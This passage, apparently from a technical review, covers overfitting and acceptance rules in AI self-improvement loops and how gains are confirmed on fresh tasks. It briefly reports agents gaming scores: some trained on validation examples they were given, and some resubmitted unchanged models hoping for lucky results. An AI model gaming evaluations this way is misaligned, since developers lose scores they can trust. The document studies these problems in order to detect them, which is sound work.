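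Competitions allow a cleaner test, because the website Kaggle splits each set of hidden answers in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two parts in 120 competitions. In the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely, and even among the top submissions any overfitting was typically below 1 point. One of these competitions had over 35,000 submissions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this robustness a deep surprise. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is also partly reassuring, as it found no overtuning in about 60% of automatic tuning runs.

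One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who use a benchmark only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running a Ladder. Another is that successful strategies are simple. Even if a researcher has seen thousands of scores, a final model that can be rebuilt from a short description can't contain much information about the particular test examples. Arora and Zhang used this idea in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) to estimate how far a model could have overfitted.

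In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this explanation on AI agents, whose memory can be wiped, unlike a researcher's. A Claude agent developed machine-learning models for eight datasets while receiving scores on a validation set. Another agent summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent with no access to the validation set rebuilt the model from the summary. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. In a separate experiment, agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. Both results suggest that little information about the validation examples reaches the final model in ordinary research.

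### Do the same reasons protect a small selection set?

The reassuring studies mostly used large test sets. Bertran and colleagues' validation sets for prediction tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the four most popular Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy had between about 3,000 and 530,000 public ones. One of the few exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found had only 90. The table shows how much luck adds to the best of many equally good versions with a 50% pass rate, if their errors are independent:

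| Tasks | Best of 80 (points) | Best of 10,000 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 12.9 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Going from 80 automated proposals to 10,000 increases the inflation by about 60%, while using 500 tasks instead of 10,000 makes it more than four times as large. Thousands of proposals are therefore not a great danger on an ImageNet-sized test, as long as the loop only selects proposals and doesn't combine lucky results the way the boosting attack does. The small size of current agent benchmarks is a bigger problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89.

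Short instructions and limited feedback don't prevent overfitting to a small set of tasks either. Identifying one of 80 versions takes fewer than seven bits of information, which is enough to select for a lot of luck on 16 tasks but not on 10,000. In Hu and Tang's loops, the instructions had at most 180 words, and in the main study the selection set influenced the proposer only through the choice of incumbent. Both features are supposed to prevent overfitting, but with 16 tasks the final scores were still 13 to 20 points too high.

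Bertran and colleagues' guarantee for yes-or-no feedback depends on size in the same way. If N is the number of possible histories and δ the allowed chance of error, the score is within

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of the truth. For the seventh improvement in a run of up to 50 attempts, N is about 14 million. The margin is 4.7 points with 5,000 validation examples, but 23.5 points with 200.

It was also easier to preserve the order of models on the large benchmarks than it is in a self-improvement loop. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the old test, so their overall order could hold on the new test even if small differences didn't. The best model led the fourth-best by 0.4 points on the old images, but both scored 72.2% on the new ones. A loop often accepts changes based on differences not much larger than 0.4 points.

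An agent that can read the selection tasks may exploit them as well as benefit from luck. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, many trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents working from a 128-token summary could not reproduce any of those 38 results, but they failed at only six of the other 64 checkpoints. Rebuilding a system from a short summary is therefore a good way to detect this kind of exploitation. It would not detect luck in a loop that edits prompts, because the summary could include a short prompt in full, and an exact copy would get the same inflated score on the same tasks.

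## Which rules for accepting changes keep real gains?

A rule stricter than greedy acceptance makes fewer false commits but also rejects more real improvements, and a loop that rejects every change never improves. A good rule therefore has to both keep bad changes out and produce a better final version by the end of a whole run.

### Five rules

Each rule in the table determines whether a promising candidate should replace the incumbent. The last column gives the smallest lead that can be enough for replacement with a selection set of 16 tasks.

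| Rule | Commit the candidate if | Smallest lead on 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | it solves more tasks than the incumbent | 1 task |
| Fixed paired test | McNemar's one-sided test gives p < 0.05 | 5 tasks |
| Select, then confirm | it scored best on half the tasks and also beats the incumbent on the other half | 1 task on the second half |
| Bayesian threshold | the best estimate of its true gain is positive | about 2 tasks in the example below |
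| PACE | a running bet on it multiplies the starting stake by 20 | 8 tasks |

With select-then-confirm, a candidate's luck on the first half of the tasks doesn't help it pass the second, but each half has only eight tasks. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent, but whose results differ from it on 20% of tasks, would still pass the second half about a third of the time.

The Bayesian threshold builds on the shrinkage rule. The developer first does a pilot run that also tests every candidate on many extra tasks, and uses it to estimate the average true effect of a proposal, μ, and the spread of true effects, s. If the candidates' errors are independent with standard deviation e, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is positive when

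measured gain > −μ × e²/s²

In the later rounds of Hu and Tang's TREC pilot, μ was −9.4 points and s was 7.1. If the difference on one task has a variance of 0.1, then e is 7.9 points with 16 tasks, and a candidate must lead by 11.7 points. With 64 tasks, a lead of 2.9 points is enough. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal has no effect.

In the first round, where μ was positive, the formula would accept some candidates that measured worse than the incumbent. Hu and Tang therefore also require a positive measured gain. They added this requirement after an early version, which estimated μ and s from the loop's own history, accepted several candidates that measured worse. In that version's run, the real gain peaked at 18.4 points and ended at 5.8.

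### PACE as a series of bets

ZayxShawn's rule, PACE, tests the two versions on one task after another and keeps a running total called wealth, which starts at 1. The wealth doesn't change when both versions solve a task or both fail it. When only one version solves a task, PACE bets half its wealth on the candidate, so the wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate solved it and by 0.5 if the other version did. The loop commits the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

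Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. The candidate from the earlier example, with 20 wins and 8 losses, ends at

1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁸ ≈ 13

PACE would reject the change unless its wins came early enough for the wealth to reach 20 at some point, although McNemar's test found the same result significant. The main reason is that PACE allows stopping after any task, which requires a stricter standard. The size of the bet matters less, since even the best fixed bet for this result, 43% of the wealth, would end at only 14.

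The size of the bet matters more for small improvements. If the candidate wins a fraction p of discordant tasks, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5 per discordant task, which is positive only if p is above 63%. A candidate that wins 60% is better than the incumbent, but its wealth tends to shrink, so testing it on more tasks is unlikely to get it accepted. Betting 20% of the wealth would lower the break-even point to 55%, but a commit would then take at least 17 wins.

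The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth can't exceed 1, whatever the stopping rule. If the game stops when the wealth reaches 20, and this happens with probability P, the average wealth is at least 20 × P, so P is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the loop checks the wealth after every task. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every task and stopping at the first significant result would produce many more false commits.

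The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, as ZayxShawn makes clear. If a loop tested 80 useless candidates and each had a 5% chance of acceptance, it would make four false commits on average. With independent tests, the chance of at least one would be 98%. On a small selection set, the true false acceptance rate can be much lower than 5%. If two equally good versions disagree on only 10 tasks, the wealth reaches 20 only if the candidate wins the first eight of them, a 1 in 256 chance. But like McNemar's test, PACE loses even its per-candidate guarantee once the loop picks among candidates or reuses tasks.

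### Large planted gains and no gains

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own prompts for school maths problems, with 40 selection tasks and 120 held-out ones. In the main experiment, the starting prompt included a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. Each run therefore offered one large, known improvement among many edits of little value. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs after the gain:

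| Model and rule | Commits per run | False commits | Harmful commits | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 ± 3 |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

PACE accepted the planted improvement every time and nothing else, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance because it could stop early. But a fixed paired test made equally good decisions, and the smaller model ended up just as accurate with greedy acceptance as with PACE. For the larger model, PACE's 20-point advantage over greedy acceptance is uncertain because greedy runs varied so much. The percentages for greedy acceptance come from only 15 to 17 commits per model, and 120 held-out tasks are too few to tell reliably whether a small change helped or hurt.

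A second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models sampled their tokens at random, which made the scores noisier. Over three runs per model, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 commits per run, of which 72 to 100% were false. PACE made fewer than one per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 4.9 points of accuracy on average. The largest model lost no accuracy even though all its commits were false, because a false commit can also be a change with no effect.

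PACE did slightly worse when the planted improvement was smaller. Removing a milder harmful instruction was worth about 18 points. Greedy acceptance gained all 18 and PACE gained 14. This fits PACE's rule, which requires a lead of at least eight tasks, or 20 points on a set of 40.

### Natural gains over whole runs

Hu and Tang tested acceptance rules on the improvements that a proposer happens to find. Their main study, which they pre-registered, also ran three stricter rules eight times in each setting. The table shows the average real gains in points with 16 selection tasks:

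| Model and task | Greedy | Fixed paired test | Select, then confirm | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. On TREC, the fixed paired test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger. It made only three commits in 16 TREC runs, compared with 41 under greedy acceptance, and none on the other two tasks. Across all four settings, the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. The Bayesian threshold did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates of μ and s came from a single pilot run.

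With 64 tasks, the fixed paired test was still 4 to 6 points behind on TREC. On GSM8K, where few proposals helped, it gained 2.7 points while greedy acceptance lost 1.1. That difference could be due to chance.

The pre-registered study did not include PACE, but Hu and Tang had tried a similar betting test with adjustable bets in smaller exploratory experiments, with three runs per setting. With 16 tasks, the test never accepted a change. With 64 tasks on TREC, it gained 16.0 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger, compared with 17.8 and 15.4 under greedy acceptance.

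The number of harmful commits was a poor guide to the final result. With 256 tasks, greedy acceptance made 54 commits for the larger model on TREC, and 16 of them lowered held-out accuracy. It still gained 20.4 points, more than any rule gained in that setting with fewer tasks, partly because only three of the 16 lowered accuracy by more than 1.8 points. The fixed paired test with 16 tasks made no harmful commits but gained only 1.8 points.

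### Why the two studies disagree

ZayxShawn's main planted improvement was worth 57 to 74 points, or at least 23 of the 40 selection tasks, so even a strict test was very unlikely to miss it. Natural improvements are often much smaller. The smaller model's first rewrites on TREC gained an average of 5.6 points in the pilot, which is about one task in 16, while the fixed paired test needs a lead of five tasks. A strict loop rejects most improvements of this size, whereas a greedy loop can build a large gain from several of them, even if it also accepts some harmful changes.

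When there is nothing to gain, as in ZayxShawn's second experiment, the best policy is to reject every change. Banking77 was close to this case for Hu and Tang's small model, but the model lost only 0.6 points under greedy acceptance. The harm from greedy acceptance therefore varies, and a strict rule's advantage varies with it.

Reusing tasks also reduces the benefit of a strict rule. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh tasks, the stricter rules did help. With 16 tasks, the average decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points under greedy acceptance, but raised it by 0.28 points under the Bayesian threshold and by 0.02 under PACE. The Bayesian threshold helped mostly by committing changes less often, in 8% of decisions compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. The changes it did commit were harmful 59% of the time, about the same as for greedy acceptance.

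Over a whole run on reused tasks, an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to beat. This lock-in may already make greedy acceptance stricter after the first few commits, which would leave fewer bad commits for a stricter rule to prevent.

### Limiting errors over the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, extend the guarantee from one decision to the whole run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find when the only evidence about a system comes from noisy tests. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and give the run a total error budget δ, such as 5%. One way to divide the budget is to give the kth test the significance level

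α(k) = δ / [k × (k + 1)]

The first test then has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The levels add up to at most 5% however many tests there are, so the chance of one or more false commits in the whole run is also at most 5%.

This guarantee has several requirements:

- The developer must fix the candidate before collecting fresh evidence about it.
- Every test must use up its share of the budget, even if it fails or someone interrupts it.
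- The definition of performance must stay the same throughout the run.
- The system must not be able to change its evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

A loop that repeatedly uses the same test results does not meet these conditions. Even when the guarantee holds, the loop may not find or accept any improvements.

The strict levels make later improvements hard to accept. With PACE's half-wealth bet, accepting a change at the tenth test would require a wealth of 2,200, which takes at least 19 wins. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their betting test would accept a candidate that wins 55% of tasks when every task is discordant. With up to 512 tasks, it would accept the candidate 29% of the time at the usual 5% level, but under 5% of the time at the tenth test's level.

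In four sets of simulated runs, 3.4 to 4.0% of runs had at least one false commit when each test had its own 5% level, compared with 0.15 to 0.20% under the shared budget. But with the shared budget, the final systems were slightly worse in all four sets, and testing took more resources. At least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only false commits were changes with no effect, so the extra strictness prevented almost no harm.

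Wu and colleagues also ran a short loop that trained an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on development images and 11.9 in a confirmation test of 25,000 random draws from a separate pool, and the loop accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the development images but nothing in the confirmation test, and the loop rejected it. The procedure can therefore accept a large improvement and reject an unproven one, but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues now describe their earlier, longer training runs as exploratory.

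### Limiting the share of bad commits

TRUST, a method from Gao and colleagues, offers a looser guarantee. It limits the expected share of harmful commits, meaning those that lower true performance by at least a set amount. In their experiments, they set the limit at 30% and counted a commit as harmful if it lost at least 10 points, so the guarantee alone would permit a loop in which every commit loses 9 points. The guarantee also assumes that reusing tasks inflates the scores of harmful candidates by at most 2 points on average, and they don't give a way to check this from the data.

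They compared TRUST with other rules in runs of 30 rounds, using two recent models, 200 selection tasks and 300 held-out ones. Agents could edit their reasoning instructions, memory and workflow. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the reading test DROP, and the programming test APPS. The table shows real gains in points, averaged over both models and five runs of each:

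| Benchmark | Greedy | PACE | TRUST | Gödel machine (Hoeffding test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.3 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| DROP | 25.7 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
| APPS | 31.0 | 27.5 | 30.5 | 5.4 |
| Average | 23.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 2.8 |

PACE beat greedy acceptance on HotpotQA and fell behind on the other two. TRUST had the highest average, but its lead of 1.2 points over greedy acceptance has a standard error of about 0.9, so it may be due to chance. TRUST was more clearly ahead on stability. Under greedy acceptance, 46% of commits brought no improvement on the held-out tasks, compared with 3% under TRUST. At some point, accuracy fell from an earlier peak by an average of 5 points under greedy acceptance and by less than 0.1 points under TRUST. Someone who deploys every new version may value this stability even if the final version is no better.

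PACE accepted only 4 to 16% of the candidates that were real improvements, compared with 38 to 60% for greedy acceptance. Yet the two rules produced similar final gains, which suggests that a few large improvements accounted for most of the gain. PACE could detect those improvements with 200 tasks.

Two versions of the statistical Gödel machine together accepted only three changes in 60 runs. One used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the worst possible variance. With 200 tasks and a 5% error budget divided equally over 30 rounds, this kind of test accepts a change only if its measured gain is more than 25 points. Wu and colleagues used more efficient tests in their own experiments, so these results probably understate what a shared error budget can achieve.

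### Gates that check a separate set of tasks

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) relies on separate tasks instead of a significance test to decide which changes to keep. Its agent, RSEA, writes itself a strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. It rewrites these after attempting one set of tasks, and performance on a second set determines whether RSEA's loop keeps the rewrite. If the rewrite at least ties with the current working version, the next rewrite starts from it. But the loop saves it as the best version only if it beats the previous best. If no rewrite beats the original agent, the loop returns the original.

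Nguyen and colleagues call the second set held-out and describe the process as "monotone-safe" because the saved version never scores below the original on that set. But the process uses those tasks to choose the winner in every round, so they are a selection set, and the saved version's score can be partly due to luck. The guarantee would cover true performance only if the second set were large enough to measure it accurately. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the two sets together had only 30 tasks. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not carry over to other tasks when the second set is small.

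RSEA solved 69.3% of ALFWorld's test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the original agent (p = 0.015). That p-value is probably too small because it treats five attempts at each task as separate pairs. RSEA solved one task fewer than the original agent on each of two other benchmarks, which had 30 and 60 test tasks. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that RSEA was never significantly worse, but if the variance per task is 0.1, even a test with 60 tasks can reliably detect only a loss of about 11 points or more.

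On the shopping benchmark WebShop, every rewrite failed the check on the second set, so RSEA returned the original agent. Another method, which had no such check, scored 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the original agent. This is the best evidence that a simple check can prevent a large drop in performance, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

A more direct comparison tested RSEA without the second set, choosing versions by their scores on the tasks used for rewriting. The resulting agent scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on ALFWorld's test tasks, almost the same as the 67.3% it scored with the second set. In this case, using the second set made the reported score much more accurate but hardly changed the agent's test performance.

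A check on the total score can also miss tasks that the old version solved and the new one fails. *Self-Harness* (2026) rejects edits to an agent's harness that lower pass rates, and recommends stronger checks when mistakes would have serious consequences. *SAGE* (2026) combines a one-sided paired test with an extra penalty for newly failed tasks. If each newly failed task counted twice, the candidate with 20 wins and 8 losses would lead by 4 instead of 12. In tests with four models and five benchmarks, SAGE helped most where the ordinary rule had accepted the most regressions, and made little difference elsewhere.

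## How should a gain be confirmed on fresh tasks and in fresh runs?

Even with a good acceptance rule, the loop's own score can be inflated, so developers need results that played no part in the search. They can change the tasks, repeat the whole run, or move the final version to a different setting, and each supports a different claim:

| What is new | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
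|---|---|---|
| Tasks of the same kind | This final version beats the starting one on such tasks | Whether another run would do as well |
| Complete runs of the loop | The loop tends to produce gains of about this size | Whether the gains extend to other kinds of work |
| Other benchmarks, or another underlying model | The changes are useful outside the setting of the search | How far outside it they remain useful |

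### Preparing the held-out test

Suppose a team has 700 coding tasks and holds out 500 of them at random. Tasks from the same software repository will then end up on both sides of the split. The loop might write a note about how one project runs its tests, and that note would also help on the project's held-out tasks. This is a real gain for a company that will use the agent on those same repositories. But to support a claim about coding in general, the team should put each repository entirely on one side of the split and use an interval that accounts for the grouping of tasks by repository.

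Tasks with different identifiers can still have the same content. Hu and Tang used identifiers to exclude their held-out questions from the search, but later found that 12 of the 600 held-out TREC questions had exact duplicates in the remaining pool. At most two of these affected any one run, and dropping all 12 barely changed the results. Leaked tasks could distort the results more in a loop that trains on its examples or copies them into a prompt.

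The held-out tasks must also leave room for improvement. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports that a new version scored 0.944 on the tasks available to the improvement loop, compared with 0.927 for the current version. Both versions scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so that test could not have confirmed a gain.

Before opening the held-out set, the team should write down which version it will test, how many attempts it will make at each task, how it will treat crashes and which analysis it will use. It should choose that version using only the loop's results, for example by taking the incumbent after round 20. If the team scores ten saved versions on the held-out tasks and reports the best, the held-out set becomes a second selection set. Hu and Tang last edited their plan 13 minutes before their first run, but wrote the analysis script ten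 minutes after it, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. They disclose this and their other deviations, such as restarting a stalled run, so readers can judge whether any of them could have favoured a result.

The team then scores the starting and final versions together on every held-out task. Reusing an old score for the starting version can mislead, because the same version can score differently from run to run. In Hu and Tang's main study, the same starting instruction scored from 61.0% to 64.3% on the same 600 GSM8K questions, apparently because server load varied.

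Suppose the loop's log shows a rise from 50% to 62%. On the 500 held-out tasks, the starting version scores 49% and the final version 54%. The final version solves 45 tasks that the starting version failed, and fails 20 that the starting version solved. If the tasks are independent, the paired standard error is 1.6 points. The team can report that the gain is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8, and that the logged gain was 7 points too high.

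Published gains don't always carry over to fresh tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found only limited generalisation to held-out tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) followed 16 lineages of evolving agents, and ten became more reliable on test tasks. That is weak evidence of a general benefit, because if the changes did nothing, ten or more would still improve by chance about 23% of the time. Reliability improved in seven of the eight lineages that focused on changing the agent's implementation and in three of the eight that focused on reflection, so the type of change may matter.

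### Going back to the loop after a failed test

If the gain is not significant, the developers will probably run the loop for longer and test again. If they test five versions on the same 500 tasks and none is better than the starting one, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test by luck is 23%, assuming independent results. They are then using the held-out set to select a version. The problem gets worse if they read the tasks that the agent failed, because they can then write changes for those tasks.

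The simplest remedy is to move the test tasks already used into the selection set and test the next version on unused ones. A team that expects to need two tests could split its 500 tasks in half, which would raise the standard error of each test from 1.6 points to 2.3.

Sun and colleagues offer a way to keep using the same tasks. Their method, REUSE, requires that the proposer learn only whether each candidate passed, and divides its error budget among all the possible sequences of passes and failures. When it tests one candidate at a time, with p successes before test number t, the significance level is

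α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

where α is the error budget for the whole run and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p successes among the earlier tests. With a budget of 5%, the first test has a level of 1.25%. A second test after a failure has 0.42%, and a third after two failures has 0.21%. REUSE normally spends part of each level on a lower bound for the gain, but a team could spend nearly all of it on the test.

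A few failures raise the number of wins required only modestly. With 65 discordant tasks, an ordinary one-sided 5% test requires 40 wins. If the whole budget goes to testing, REUSE requires 42 wins on the first attempt and 45 on the third, so the version with 45 wins and 20 losses would pass even after two failures. The requirement rises much more in a long search with many candidates and successes, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. The guarantee no longer holds if the developers look at scores or individual tasks.

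Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in loops of 200 rounds that tuned a classifier of forest types, with up to eight candidates per round. REUSE accepted no false changes, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules were false. The classifier's final accuracy with REUSE was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. But the loops had thousands of test examples, and on an agent benchmark with a few hundred tasks, many real improvements would be too small for REUSE to accept.

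### How much a small audit helps

A team may not have hundreds of tasks to spare, so Hu and Tang examined how well a smaller audit set would work. They took the incumbent after 19 rounds from 151 runs with 16 selection tasks, and compared several estimates of its gain with its gain on 300 held-out tasks. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, and both error columns are in points:

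| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's own scores, after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 unused tasks | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 unused tasks | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused tasks | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

An audit scores only the starting version and the incumbent, so with 64 tasks it takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 planned for the loop's candidates. Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average bias, but it cannot correct for luck that all the candidates in a round share. As a result, under greedy acceptance its average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

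An audit of 64 tasks is still too small to confirm a small gain. The average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points, barely more than the typical error. Some of that error comes from the 300 tasks used to estimate the true gain, but the audit alone would have a standard error of about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take roughly 430 tasks, assuming the versions disagreed at the same rate.

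An audit can be less accurate than the loop's own scores if the selection set is large. With 256 selection tasks, the loop's scores were biased upward by only 1.8 points and had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-task audit. The audit was unbiased, but it was noisier because it used fewer tasks. A team with a large selection set needs a large audit set to learn anything new about the size of the gain.

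### SIREN: choosing and measuring with the same pool

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to use one pool of tasks for both the final choice and the measurement. Their method, SIREN, begins when a search over prompts or programs has finished, and works as follows:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the candidates that the search produced.
2. Split the evaluation tasks at random into a selection part and a measurement part.
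3. Give each candidate a weight that rises smoothly with its score on the selection part, and calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the measurement part.
4. Repeat this with several random splits, and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap over tasks, which gives each task a random weight and applies it wherever that task appears.

The bootstrap randomly reweights tasks rather than splits because the splits overlap. Ten splits of the same 1,000 tasks contain much less information than ten separate samples would. The random task weights also affect the selection step, so the interval includes the uncertainty about which candidates should get the most weight.

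SIREN estimates how well this weighted choice from the frozen shortlist would do on new tasks. This is different from the accuracy of the top-scoring candidate, the one most developers would deploy. SIREN uses smooth weights because one task can change the winner when two candidates are nearly tied, and the approximation behind the interval then fails. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the target as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, and 93.7 to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

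SIREN's theory assumes a fixed shortlist and a smooth selection rule. The method does not rerun the search, so its interval leaves out the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended adaptive search to future work. If a loop's final incumbent has already won many rounds on the evaluation tasks, splitting those tasks again would not remove the luck accumulated in those rounds. In the main experiments, the search used a separate pool of tasks.

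Those experiments used the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Two search methods tuned prompts for 11 models under four computing budgets, which gave 176 configurations with shortlists of six or ten candidates. The winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value for SIREN's weighted choice, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's own estimates were on average within about 0.2 points of that value. The choice of estimate also affected decisions about whether to deploy the tuned prompt, since SIREN matched the reference on whether tuning beat the default in 167 configurations and the winner's score matched it in 109.

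Most of that difference arose because the reference also gave weight to weaker candidates, which made the winner look too good, and not because of the winner's curse. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 configurations. Even this second comparison treats the observed questions as the whole population, so it can't detect a candidate that was lucky on those questions.

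Simulations with known true accuracies give clearer evidence. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 tasks, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained it 94 to 95% of the time. In one test with complete reruns of the search on law questions, SIREN's estimate was 0.66 points above the score of the same weighted choice on unused questions, a gap that chance could easily explain. A developer who will deploy one particular prompt would still get a more direct answer by testing that prompt on unused tasks.

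### Running the whole loop again

Running the loop again shows whether its gain was typical. Each new run should start from the original system with new random seeds and, if possible, a new selection set. Hu and Tang drew new selection tasks for each of their eight runs. If every run had used the same 16 tasks, the same lucky changes might have been selected repeatedly, making the loop look more consistent than it is.

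The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs. With 16 selection tasks, the smaller model's gains on TREC had a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs. Three such runs would give a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, while the eight that Hu and Tang completed gave about 7. With 256 selection tasks, the standard deviation was only about 2 points, so three runs would give about 5 points either way. A larger selection set can therefore reduce the total compute needed to evaluate the loop, even though each run uses more.

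Results vary more between runs when the test is small. Ye and colleagues ran ReasoningBank three times on the 48 WebArena tasks that involve several websites, and the best and worst success rates differed by 10.4 points, or only five tasks.

The team should report every run, including those that failed. If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, the best of eight runs would on average end about 11 points above the mean. The final version from that run may really be that good, and a company could reasonably deploy it after testing it on unused tasks. But a reader who repeats the loop should expect the average gain.

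The team should also choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result becomes significant produces false positives. For the loops that started from a competent instruction, Hu and Tang reported the four planned runs separately from the four they added later. On TREC, the larger selection set led by 6.5 points in the planned runs and 5.6 in the added ones, and neither difference was significant.

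### Other benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether gains carried over to withheld benchmarks. Teams of five Claude agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with harmful requests, in small open models. The agents were improving other models rather than themselves, but the statistical problem is the same because each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

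For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise the average score on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but could not see the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden in files that only the evaluation program could read. For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If training had no effect there, this would happen only about once in 1,000 times.

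Some hidden benchmarks were closer to the original ones than others. For power-seeking, the hidden tasks were unseen games from the same collection. The hidden tasks for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in its data, required tool use, unlike the original benchmarks. Methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of the original benchmarks probably helped. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, because gains in earlier studies it cites shrank or vanished on new tasks.

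Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Because the benchmark was then no longer a fresh test of the chosen methods, they relied on Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every behaviour and length of conversation.

A hidden benchmark also protects against agents that resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, because a lucky score on the original benchmarks gives the model no advantage on the hidden one. Agents did this in 26 of 1,601 submissions, and one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard.

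Training that improves a model on one kind of task can make it worse at another. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed Chen and colleagues' check for lost abilities, because with 200 prompts the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But ten drops out of ten are as unlikely to happen by chance as ten gains out of ten, so the training probably made the models worse at following instructions.

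Srikanth and colleagues tested their self-improved research agent on tasks further from the original ones. Three of their four outside benchmarks came from task families that the loop had used, but the fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any selection task. Some of the largest gains came on that benchmark, which makes it unlikely that the agent had only learned tricks specific to the selection tasks.

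### Other underlying models

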